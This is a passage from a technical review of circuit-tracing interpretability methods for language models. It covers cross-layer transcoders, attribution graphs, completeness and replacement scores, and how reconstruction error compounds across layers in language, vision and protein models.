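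Even so, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs worth the extra compute. With equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute, but a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. The researchers added that per-layer transcoders can also give interesting results and might be easier for other groups to train. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, reported replications and extensions of the circuit-tracing work.

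### Making training cheaper

Most of the decoder computation is unnecessary in principle, because an inactive feature contributes nothing to the output. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that skipping inactive features could cut the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but they hadn't implemented this. Draye and colleagues' software starts skipping inactive features once few enough features are active. In their Llama run, L0 fell below 100 within the first third of training.

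Communication between GPUs is another bottleneck. In Ameisen and colleagues' setup, each GPU holds some of the features and computes what they contribute to the output, and the GPUs then add up these contributions for every layer. A CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders need the same number of operations per GPU, but the CLT transfers $L$ times as much data. Ameisen and colleagues suggested splitting the decoders by output dimension instead, so that the GPUs exchange only the active features. Zhuo and colleagues combined this with sparse decoding on 128 GPUs and cut the time per training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds.

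They also changed how the CLT selects its active features. With JumpReLU, researchers can't predict L0 from the strength of the penalty, so they may have to repeat an expensive run several times. When Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features per token, their JumpReLU run stalled at 452 and ended with 41% of its features dead. Their TopK versions ended with only about 3% dead. But this comparison used a quadratic penalty on L0 from *Gemma Scope 2*, so it doesn't show how many features would die under the tanh penalty.

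Cross-Layer TopK pools the features of all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, multiplies each activation by the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vector, and keeps the 360 features with the highest scores. Training determines how many of these go to each layer, whereas ordinary TopK would give every layer 10. Most layers from 10 to 22, which are among the hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 active features per token, while the last layer received 0.9.

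The distribution partly reflects the cross-layer design. Layer 3 received 13.8 active features although its own output is fairly easy to predict, probably because early features can help reconstruct all the later layers. The last layers need few features of their own because earlier features already write to them. The number of CLT features in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much that layer's MLP computes.

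### Shorter paths, and what they hide

The main benefit of this extra training is shorter circuits. Ameisen and colleagues measured the length of paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighting each path by its influence. With 10 million features in total, they report an average length of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, alongside the two graphs for a prompt about capital cities. They also compared the distribution of path lengths over a set of pretraining texts, and they consider shorter paths one of the CLT's most important advantages.

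The prompt `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:`, which the model should continue with "Denmark", is an example of amplification. With per-layer transcoders, its graph contains a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT's graph, Copenhagen features in layer 1 replace the whole chain. Researchers could also have grouped the copies by hand, but the CLT does this during training. It also makes it less likely that a missing feature for one step will stop researchers from tracing a path further back. If per-layer transcoders captured each of the seven steps with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, they would capture all seven only 48% of the time.

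Besides repetition, the longer graph contains an interaction that is missing from the CLT's graph. Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Per-layer transcoders are approximations too, so their graph doesn't prove that the model works this way. But to the extent that the model does, the CLT is unfaithful to it, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

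The difference would appear if someone intervened partway through. In the example where three layers double the Copenhagen direction, suppose an experimenter removes the 2 units that the second layer wrote. The stream is back at 2 units, so the model's third layer adds 2, for a total of 4. The CLT feature computed its activation before the second layer, so it still writes 4 units in the third, for a total of 6. Without the intervention both totals are 8, so the problem doesn't show up in reconstruction error.

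If the layers instead compute the feature in parallel, each from the original input, removing one layer's contribution leaves the others unchanged in the model, as the CLT predicts. Merging features is therefore accurate for cross-layer superposition but wrong for step-by-step amplification. Path length falls in both cases, so the drop from 3.7 to 2.3 doesn't show which is more common.

Experiments that add a feature to the model must account for this. Suppose a researcher adds the Copenhagen feature's three decoder vectors, of 1, 2 and 4 units, to a run in which the concept was absent, intending to add a total of 7 units. The first vector adds 1 unit to the stream. The second layer doubles this to 2, and the second vector raises it to 4. The third layer doubles that to 8, and the third vector raises it to 12. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by setting the MLP outputs to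 values computed in advance, so that the layers can't amplify the added vectors.

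## Turning the replacement into a readable graph for one prompt (2025–2026)

With a transcoder for every MLP layer, researchers can trace a prediction back to the words of the prompt. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues did this with a greedy search that kept a few large contributions and left out whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the search with an attribution graph, which starts with every active feature and every reconstruction error on the prompt. They compute how much each part influences the output before removing the less important ones.

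### The local replacement model

Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders gives a replacement model, but this model is a poor basis for explaining a single prediction. Each transcoder's error changes the input to later layers, so their transcoders receive vectors that the original model never produced. The replacement model may therefore predict a different word, and tracing its computation would then explain the wrong prediction.

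Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalization scales, and the input and output of every MLP layer at every token.
2. They replace each MLP layer with its transcoder and hold the attention patterns and normalization scales at the recorded values.
3. At every layer $l$ and token $t$, they add a constant error vector $\epsilon^{(l,t)} = y^{(l,t)} - \hat y^{(l,t)}$, where $y$ is the recorded MLP output and $\hat y$ is the transcoder's prediction of it.

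The output now matches the original model's exactly. The first layer receives the same embeddings, and the frozen attention moves the same information. Adding the error to the transcoder's output gives $\hat y + (y - \hat y) = y$, so the second layer also receives its original input. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the logits.

The local replacement model would match the original model exactly even if its transcoders always output zero, because the error vectors would then contain the whole MLP output. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose a layer outputs $2u$, and $u$ is 3 on this prompt, so the output is 6. The layer's transcoder instead has a feature that responds to another quantity, $v$, which tends to be large when $u$ is. The transcoder outputs 5, and the error term adds the missing 1. If an experimenter now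 sets $u$ to 0 and leaves $v$ alone, the real layer outputs 0, but its replacement still outputs 6.

Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge further away. Only experiments that change something inside the original model can test whether its mechanisms match the replacement's.

### Nodes and edges

The only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is the activation function of each feature. Everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear, so contributions add up as they did for a pair of transcoders. The graph has four kinds of node:

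- A token node stands for the embedding of one token in the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one feature that is active at one token.
- An error node stands for the error vector at one layer and token.
- An output node stands for one candidate for the next token.

Edges run from token, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. An error node has no incoming edges because its vector is a constant, so tracing stops there. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

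$$E_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{l=l_s}^{l_t-1}\big(d_s^{(l)}\big)^{\top} J^{(l)}_{s,t}\,e_t$$

This extends the earlier weight formula for two CLT features with the matrix $J^{(l)}_{s,t}$, which converts the encoder vector $e_t$ into the direction at layer $l$ and the source's token that the target responds to. The matrix sums all the routes from there to the target. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head with its frozen pattern. A per-layer transcoder feature writes to only one layer, so its sum has a single term. For a token or error node, the embedding or error vector replaces the activation times the decoder vector.

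In the earlier example, the direct weight was 1.1 and the weight through a head was 0.7. Suppose the head attends to the source's own token with an attention weight of 0.4, and the source's activation is 3. The edge is then $3\times(1.1+0.4\times0.7)=4.14$. Apart from bias terms, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so computing them one at a time would be slow. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives all the edges into one target at once. The pass starts with the target feature's encoder vector at the point where the feature reads the stream. It then runs backwards through the original model, blocking gradients at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization scales. This leaves a vector at each earlier layer and token, and its dot product with what a source wrote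 there gives the edge. Gradients usually only estimate the effect of a larger change, but here they are exact because the blocked model is linear.

For an output node, the pass starts with the vector that the final matrix uses to score the token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Without the subtraction, a feature that raised all logits equally would seem to matter even though it wouldn't change any probabilities.

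The method needs one backward pass per target, so the computation grows with the number of active features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that runs the method on models with up to 14 billion parameters. By default, the library includes the ten most likely next tokens in the graph, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability.

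### Influence along paths

A feature can matter a great deal without a direct edge to the output. To measure its indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues first turn the edges into shares, so that the shares of all the inputs to a node add up to 1. They then sum over paths of every length:

$$P_{t,s} = \frac{|E_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'}|E_{s'\to t}|}, \qquad R = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I-P)^{-1} - I$$

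Each entry of $P^k$ sums the strengths of all paths with $k$ links between two nodes, where a path's strength is the product of the shares along it. A node's influence is its entry in the output node's row of $R$. If there are several output nodes, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the output nodes' probabilities.

For example, suppose an output receives 0.7 of its input from feature B, 0.2 from a token and 0.1 from an error node. Feature B receives 0.5 of its input from feature A and 0.5 from an error node, and feature A receives all of its input from a token. Feature A has no direct edge to the output, but its influence through B is $0.7\times0.5=0.35$.

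The shares use absolute values, so they also count features that suppress others, which the 2024 search missed. But influence doesn't measure net effect. If three inputs contribute +5, −5 and +1, the first two cancel, yet each gets a 45% share and the third gets only 9%.

### Two scores for what is missing

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at tokens rather than error nodes. In the example, the direct edge from the token contributes 0.2, and the path through A and B contributes $0.7\times0.5\times1=0.35$. The score is therefore 0.55, and the remaining 0.45 comes from the two error nodes.

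The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs instead. For every feature and output node, it takes the share of input that doesn't come from errors, then averages these shares, weighted by the node's influence. The output itself gets a weight of 1:

$$\frac{1\times0.9 + 0.7\times0.5 + 0.35\times1}{1 + 0.7 + 0.35} = \frac{1.60}{2.05} \approx 0.78$$

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. Only half of B's input is explained, but 90% of the output's input and all of A's are, and both count towards the average. The replacement score multiplies the shares along a path, so a gap at one step reduces the credit for everything before it.

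The difference between the two scores grows with path length. In a chain of seven links where each step receives 10% of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is $0.9^7\approx0.48$. For a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Part of a CLT's advantage on the replacement score may therefore come from its shorter paths, which can leave out steps that the model takes. Neither score measures whether the features are right, since the transcoder in the example with $u$ and $v$ could have zero error and still respond to the wrong quantity.

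Error nodes can make a behavior impossible to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph did not show where the features behind the refusal came from.

To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank its nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then prune the edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They count the removed nodes as errors when they score the pruned graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the 80% node threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. They call their choice of thresholds arbitrary.

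### An invented acronym

Their first worked example is the prompt `The National Digital Analytics Group (N`, which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The organization doesn't exist, so the model can't have memorized its acronym.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts and with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. At the last token, these later features promote outputs with D as the first letter. Corresponding features promote A as the second letter and G as the third, and together they feed features that promote "DAG". Attention heads carry the information from each word to the last token, where MLP layers amplify it. Other features, which respond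 to being inside an acronym or after an initial N, also raise the logit of "DAG".

"National" has very little influence in the graph, although the model has to account for the N that is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph doesn't record.

The researchers made the groups of features mentioned above by hand, and call them supernodes. Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and none of the automatic clustering methods the researchers tried could produce all the groups they needed.

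Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite a figure of about two hours for an experienced person to read one graph. Their automated method tests each feature on four or five related prompts and uses fixed rules to group features by what they respond to. On a graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma 2 2B, it sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The grouped features had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-annotated version used only 21 features and scored 0.70 and 0.30. Yet the two versions did about equally well when their groups were used to switch the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin (40 and 38 successes out of 49). A selection of features can therefore be useful even if its replacement score is low.

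### The fixed weights behind addition

A graph describes one prompt, but for addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check whether the same circuit appears on other prompts. They started with the prompt `calc: 36+59=` in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path in the graph computes the last digit, while others estimate the size of the sum with low or medium precision. A feature for sums that end in 5 and features for sums near 92 then combine to give 95.

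The last-digit path includes a "6 + 9" lookup feature, the kind that prompted the work on MOLTs. Such an intermediate step is unavoidable. A feature that reads only the two numbers $a$ and $b$ has a pre-activation of the form $h(a,b)=f(a)+g(b)+c$, and therefore

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. The lookup features avoid this by recognizing particular pairs, and later features can collect all the pairs with the same sum.

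The researchers also looked at the fixed weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Most of a model's fixed weights are hard to interpret because of interference, so they kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most connections among these features made sense. For instance, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. The circuit for 36 + 59 is therefore part of a larger one that also handles other sums.

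Addition also allows an unusually strict check on feature labels, because researchers can plot a feature's activity for every possible sum. These plots showed that the researchers had mislabeled some features. Based on ordinary text examples, they had labeled a "6 + 9" feature as representing any sum ending in 5. They expect such errors to be more common for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, where no complete plot is possible.

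### Latent planning in models of different sizes

The same procedure works with per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used them to trace Gemma 3 4B's answers about pictures, with the image's embeddings as additional sources. The most extensive use on open language models is in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which compares five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

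The study tests whether a model prepares for a word before writing it. It counts this as planning only if an internal representation of the future word causes the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a suitable lead-up to it (backward planning). A probe that predicts the future word from the model's activations isn't enough evidence of planning, because the model may not use that information.

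The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the mid-sized models did so less often.

In the largest model's graph for this sentence, features for "accountant" are already active on "is". They feed features that promote "a" or "an", and these raise the logit of "an". To test this path in the model, the researchers set the planning features to zero, which made "an" less likely when a model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely when a model had been wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", which the models produce by default.

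The "accountant" features might instead write in a direction that favours "an", without any intermediate step. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again but held all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so much of it must pass through later features, as the graph indicates.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had planning features, but far fewer of these features were active when the models wrongly chose "a". Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the smaller models' failures. In a similar test with "is" and "are", small models wrote "there are 1 dog", getting the number right but the verb wrong.

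Rhyming couplets gave a more mixed result. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and builds the line towards it. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features for the sound of the rhyme were active at the end of the first line, and replacing them with features for another sound made the 14-billion-parameter model use the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. The models therefore planned the rhyme in advance but showed little sign of choosing the earlier words to lead up to it.

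The study also shows how a missing feature can affect the conclusions. In Chinese, a measure word comes before its noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The graphs often had features for the coming noun but none for the specific measure word. Swapping the noun features between ten sentences produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time, but holding the other features fixed roughly halved the effect. So later MLP layers probably contribute a step that is part of the transcoders' error. Similarly, the graphs for "is" and "are" had features for the number 1 more often than for larger numbers, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected the model or the transcoders.

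### Why attention went where it did

In the couplets, features active near the end of the second line make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where the rhyme features are. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns can't contain this link, so the researchers had to establish it separately, by weakening the second-line features and observing which heads' attention patterns changed.

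On some prompts, this omission removes the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features at the earlier token feeding the output, so the model said "Sally" because the word had occurred before. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another. A plausible explanation is induction, in which a head attends to the token that followed the current word last time, but the graph contains nothing about the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

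Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the model's answer back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that were active on correct answers and mattered in experiments, but they could only guess how these features guided attention.

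Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before the softmax, a head's score for looking from position $q$ to position $k$ is

$$x_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_k$$

Writing both stream vectors as sums of features splits the score into a contribution from every pair of features, one at each position. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs per head, but the largest contributions were often readable. In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", only in the part of these heads that determines where they attend, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted other typical aunt names. In the multiple-choice example, the heads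 attended more to positions where "correct answer" features were active.

The extension complicates the MLP part of the graph. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so it is hard to tell which heads carried the link. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, but this makes steps through the MLP layers nonlinear again, the problem transcoders were meant to solve. The pairs also explain only the score for one position, while an attention pattern depends on how that score compares with all the others. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring features and graphs, now lists a tool from the group OpenMOSS that combines circuit tracing with a replacement for the attention layers.

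### Features that matter by being silent

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature is off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off. A graph for that prompt includes the basketball features but omits the "can't answer" features they helped suppress.

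Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one of the two.

Such comparisons can also reveal how much of a circuit is specific to one prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT-based graph for GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One of the graph's influential features promotes end years from about 10 to 30, as it should, but when the researchers varied the start year, the feature contributed only for start years from 1706 to 1714. The graph therefore doesn't show which features do this job for a war that began in 1750.

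## How much of the MLPs is reconstructed, and how large the error stays at scale (2025–2026)

In an attribution graph, tracing stops at the error nodes, and their weight depends on how closely the transcoders match the MLP layers. Researchers measure both the error in each layer and how well the model works once transcoders replace every MLP layer, because small errors in individual layers don't guarantee that the whole model still works.

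### The largest CLTs

Ameisen and colleagues report the normalized reconstruction error, averaged over layers, of the largest CLT they trained on each of two models. The error was about 11.5% on the 18-layer research model, where the CLT had 10 million features and an L0 of 88, and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it had 30 million features and an L0 of 235.

The errors are larger than these percentages suggest. If the percentages are squared errors divided by the variance of the output, as in FVU, then the relative length of the error vector is their square root. The error vector is then typically about a third as long as the normalized output in the research model ($\sqrt{0.115}\approx0.34$) and almost half as long in Haiku ($\sqrt{0.217}\approx0.47$).

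However, the CLTs use very few features. L0 here counts the active features in all layers together, and the research model has 17 MLP layers because its first block has none. Its CLT therefore has to reconstruct 17 output vectors from an average of 88 active features per token, or about five per layer.

Haiku's error is almost twice the research model's, although its CLT has three times as many features and more than twice the L0. This suggests that more capable models are harder to reconstruct, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the CLTs' training data also differed. The research model's CLT was trained only on pretraining text, while Haiku's was also trained on data from the later stage that turns a model into an assistant.

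### Replacing every MLP layer at once

A harder test is to run the full replacement model, with no error terms and with attention patterns recomputed. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest CLT for the research model, the two matched on 50% of prompts.

The prompts were short excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. To leave out trivial predictions, Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the research model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This makes the test harder, because a tiny error can change the top token if the original model gives "summer" 35% and "year" 33%, while even a large error would not change a prediction made with 99% confidence. The match rate might be higher on ordinary text, but it is unclear by how much, because the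 filter also removed tokens that the model got wrong, and many of those predictions are probably uncertain too.

Errors in single layers compound when all layers are replaced. Let $x$ be the residual stream before some MLP layer in the original model, and $x+\delta$ the stream at the same point in the replacement model. Write $f$ for the MLP layer and $\hat f$ for its transcoder. Leaving attention aside, the difference after the layer is

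$$\delta' = \delta + \big[\hat f(x+\delta)-\hat f(x)\big] + \big[\hat f(x)-f(x)\big]$$

The last bracket is the transcoder's error on the original input, which FVU measures. The bracket before it is the transcoder's response to an input that already contains errors. Ordinary training never covers this case because it uses only inputs from the original model.

For example, suppose each of 16 layers adds an error of length 1, all in unrelated directions. If the transcoders didn't respond to earlier errors, the total error would have length $\sqrt{16}=4$. The MLP outputs also add up from layer to layer, so this total might be no larger relative to the stream than the error after one layer. But if every transcoder also stretches the incoming error by 10%, the total reaches about 9.8. Attention increases the error further, since a head that reads a distorted stream may attend to the wrong token.

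### Compounding in vision and protein models

Two studies outside language show more directly how the errors build up. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The vision part of CLIP splits an image into patches and processes them as tokens, along with an extra token that summarizes the image. For each of its 12 MLP layers, the CLTs had 16 features per dimension of the residual stream, and in the TopK versions 128 of these were active on each token.

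Averaged over the layers, the CLTs explained between 85% and 95% of the variance. Chatzoudis and colleagues then replaced more and more MLP layers, starting from the end of the model, and measured how often it still classified images correctly. For the version with larger patches, the results on 100 classes from the ImageNet dataset were:

| MLP layers replaced | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
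| None | 80.42% | 80.42% |
| Last 2 | 80.74% | 80.58% |
| Last 5 | 80.02% | 80.44% |
| Last 9 | 76.54% | 75.36% |
| All 12 | 70.10% | 68.90% |

Replacing the last five layers barely reduced performance. Increasing the number of replaced layers from nine to twelve reduced it by more than six points, even though the first layers were among the easiest to reconstruct in the layer-by-layer results, which came from another image dataset. This is probably because an early error passes through many more layers.

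When the researchers replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers only at the summary token, accuracy stayed at 80.86%. The classification depends on that token, but it still received information from patches whose MLP layers were intact. So the CLT can reproduce the MLP outputs at that one position well enough, and most of the accuracy loss comes from errors in the patches.

Average error is also an unreliable guide to final accuracy, evidently because some errors do more harm than others of the same size. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, the JumpReLU and TopK CLTs both explained 93.7% of the variance for the version with smaller patches. With all layers replaced, the JumpReLU CLT classified 62.45% of images correctly and the TopK CLT 58.82%, compared with 65.97% for the original model.

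Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, separated two sources of compounding. They worked with ESM2-8M, a small model with six layers that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. Their CLT had 3,200 features per layer, 16 of them active at a time. They trained classifiers and other predictors on the original model's final MLP output and tested whether these still worked on the CLT's version of it. They computed that version in three ways:

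- In the direct version, every encoder reads the original model's stream, so errors can't build up.
- In the sequential version, errors from earlier MLP replacements stay in the stream, but the outputs of the attention heads are held at their original values.
- In the full version, the attention heads also read the distorted stream.

The direct version did best and the full version worst, with a large gap between the sequential and full versions. So distorted attention causes much of the degradation in this model.

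Tsui and colleagues' main results come from the sequential version. The CLT recovered 89% of the original performance at recognizing protein families and 82% at predicting the effects of mutations. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's lower figure of 50%, because Anthropic's test recomputed attention and because a classifier can keep working even if much of the output has changed.

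The two studies' results differ on whether CLTs are better than per-layer transcoders. In the vision model, the two performed about equally, with per-layer transcoders slightly ahead when all the layers were replaced. In the protein model, the CLT had an average F1 score of 0.82 for recognizing families, compared with 0.50 for per-layer transcoders and 0.92 for the original model. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into a score between 0 and 1.) Sparsity may be one reason for the difference. With 16 active features per layer, a CLT can use up to 96 features to reconstruct the sixth layer, while a per-layer transcoder can use only 16. With 128 per layer, as in the vision model, the additional features may matter less.

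### More features, with diminishing returns

Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs with more features had lower error on both the research model and Haiku. L0 stayed about the same on the research model and fell on Haiku. The larger CLTs also trained for longer, so the gains don't come from the number of features alone.

The researchers also scored the attribution graphs for 260 of their filtered prompts. Switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the average replacement and completeness scores the most. Adding features also improved them substantially, but the gains diminished with size. The earlier replacement scores of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders come from a single "telephone" prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which is one of a set of simple prompts the researchers used while developing the method.

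Some of the added features split concepts that a smaller CLT already covers. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found features that were active on some of them but none that was active on all. The features became more specific as the CLTs grew. Such splitting can lower the error, because a specialized feature fits its own contexts better, but it makes the graphs harder to read.

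Adding features to a CLT helps least on unusual inputs. Suppose there is room for one more feature. A feature for a concept that occurs on one token in 1,000 lowers the average squared error by 0.001 if it removes one unit each time. A feature for a concept that occurs on one token in 10 million would lower the average by only 0.00001, even if it removed 100 units each time. Training therefore favours the common concept, although omitting the rare one causes a much larger error wherever it occurs. The rare concept is also harder to learn, because even a run of 3 billion tokens contains it only about 300 times.

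This helps to explain why error nodes dominated the graph for the malware request in scrambled spelling. Ameisen and colleagues didn't find the result surprising, because strings such as "SEaRChEs fOS" are so far from typical text. But it limits what the method can be used for, since attempts to get around a model's safeguards often rely on strange inputs, and the average error over ordinary text doesn't show how large the error will be on them.

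### Gemma Scope 2 and the effect of model size

McDougall and colleagues have trained transcoders that could be used to test whether the error grows with the size of the language model, because they have the same numbers of features and the same target L0s across models of different sizes. The set covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each layer has transcoders with about 16,000 and 256,000 features and target L0s of 10 and 100, with and without a skip path. Four layers of each model also have versions with other numbers of features and target L0s. CLTs are available only for the two smallest models, with 256,000 and 512,000 features and target L0s of 50 and 150.

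The transcoders learned from the same kind of text as Gemma 3's own pretraining data. McDougall and colleagues first rescaled the activations so that their average squared length was 1, which let them reuse the same settings across layers. They used JumpReLU and penalized departures from a target L0, written $L^*$ here:

$$\mathcal L = \|y-\hat y\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,(L_0-L^*)^2$$

With a target of 100, an L0 of 80 and an L0 of 120 both add $8\lambda$ to the loss. An ordinary penalty would keep shrinking as L0 fell below 100. A second penalty discourages features that are active on a large share of tokens.

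Training a CLT from scratch takes much longer, so they built each one from single-layer networks that were already trained. Joining these networks directly produced many near-copies of the same feature. To avoid this, they went through the layers in order and, for each feature they kept, excluded the most similar features in later layers. They started the resulting CLT with a high target L0 and lowered it over 50,000 training steps.

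They also fine-tuned a few of the networks on a loss that includes the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those with the replacement in place:

$$\frac{\text{MSE}+\alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

MSE is the squared reconstruction error. The factor $\alpha$ scales the two terms to the same size, and training treats it as a constant, so $\beta=1$ gives them equal weight. The combined loss addresses the problem that squared error doesn't depend on which parts of the output later layers use.

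McDougall and colleagues evaluated their models on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, measuring both FVU and the increase in the language model's loss. Skip paths lowered FVU at a given L0 for both transcoders and CLTs. On one acronym prompt in the 1-billion-parameter model, the CLT needed fewer features than per-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output, which agrees with Anthropic's findings.

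However, the paper doesn't compare the transcoders' error across the five models at the same width and L0, so it doesn't show whether the error grows with model size. There are reasons to expect that it does. The largest Gemma 3 model has a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but its transcoders have no more features. OpenAI's 2024 study of SAEs made this comparison and found that, at a fixed L0, larger language models needed more features to reach the same error. Anthropic's results for the research model and Haiku also suggest that error grows with model size. It would be fairly easy to test this for transcoders, because the Gemma Scope 2 weights are public.

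### Why the published figures are hard to compare

Other groups measured different things, so their results don't fill the gap. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. These CLTs leave roughly twice as much variance unexplained as Anthropic's CLT for the research model, yet both graph scores are higher than the 0.61 and 0.80 of Anthropic's "telephone" graph.

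The choice of prompts could account for part of this. Draye and colleagues show a graph for `The opposite of "large" is` with a replacement score of 0.77, and easy prompts like this may depend mostly on common features. The graph scores also depend on the direction of the errors, because even a large error has little effect on the scores if later features and the output barely respond to it. The scores therefore don't show that the Llama CLT is the better replacement.

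Compressing the training activations may also add to the error. Draye and colleagues store them as 8-bit integers, which introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5% before the CLT is trained. If this figure is a ratio of lengths, it adds only about 1.6% to the squared error, but if it is already a squared error, it is larger than the total error of Anthropic's CLT for the research model.

Even the basic error measures can differ widely for the same reconstruction. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) trained transcoders for the MLP layers of a chess model and sparse replacements for its attention layers. It reports that the average length of the error is below 0.3 of the average length of the output in every layer, and that the explained variance is above 0.6. The error looks small by the first measure, but the second allows an FVU of up to 0.4.

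Both can be true because only the explained variance leaves out the mean. Suppose every output is a fixed vector of length 10 plus a varying part of length 5 at right angles to it, and the error always has length 3. The output's length is $\sqrt{100+25}\approx11.2$, so the ratio of lengths is $3/11.2\approx0.27$. The ratio of squared lengths is $9/125\approx0.07$. But the FVU is $9/25=0.36$, because its denominator includes only the varying part.

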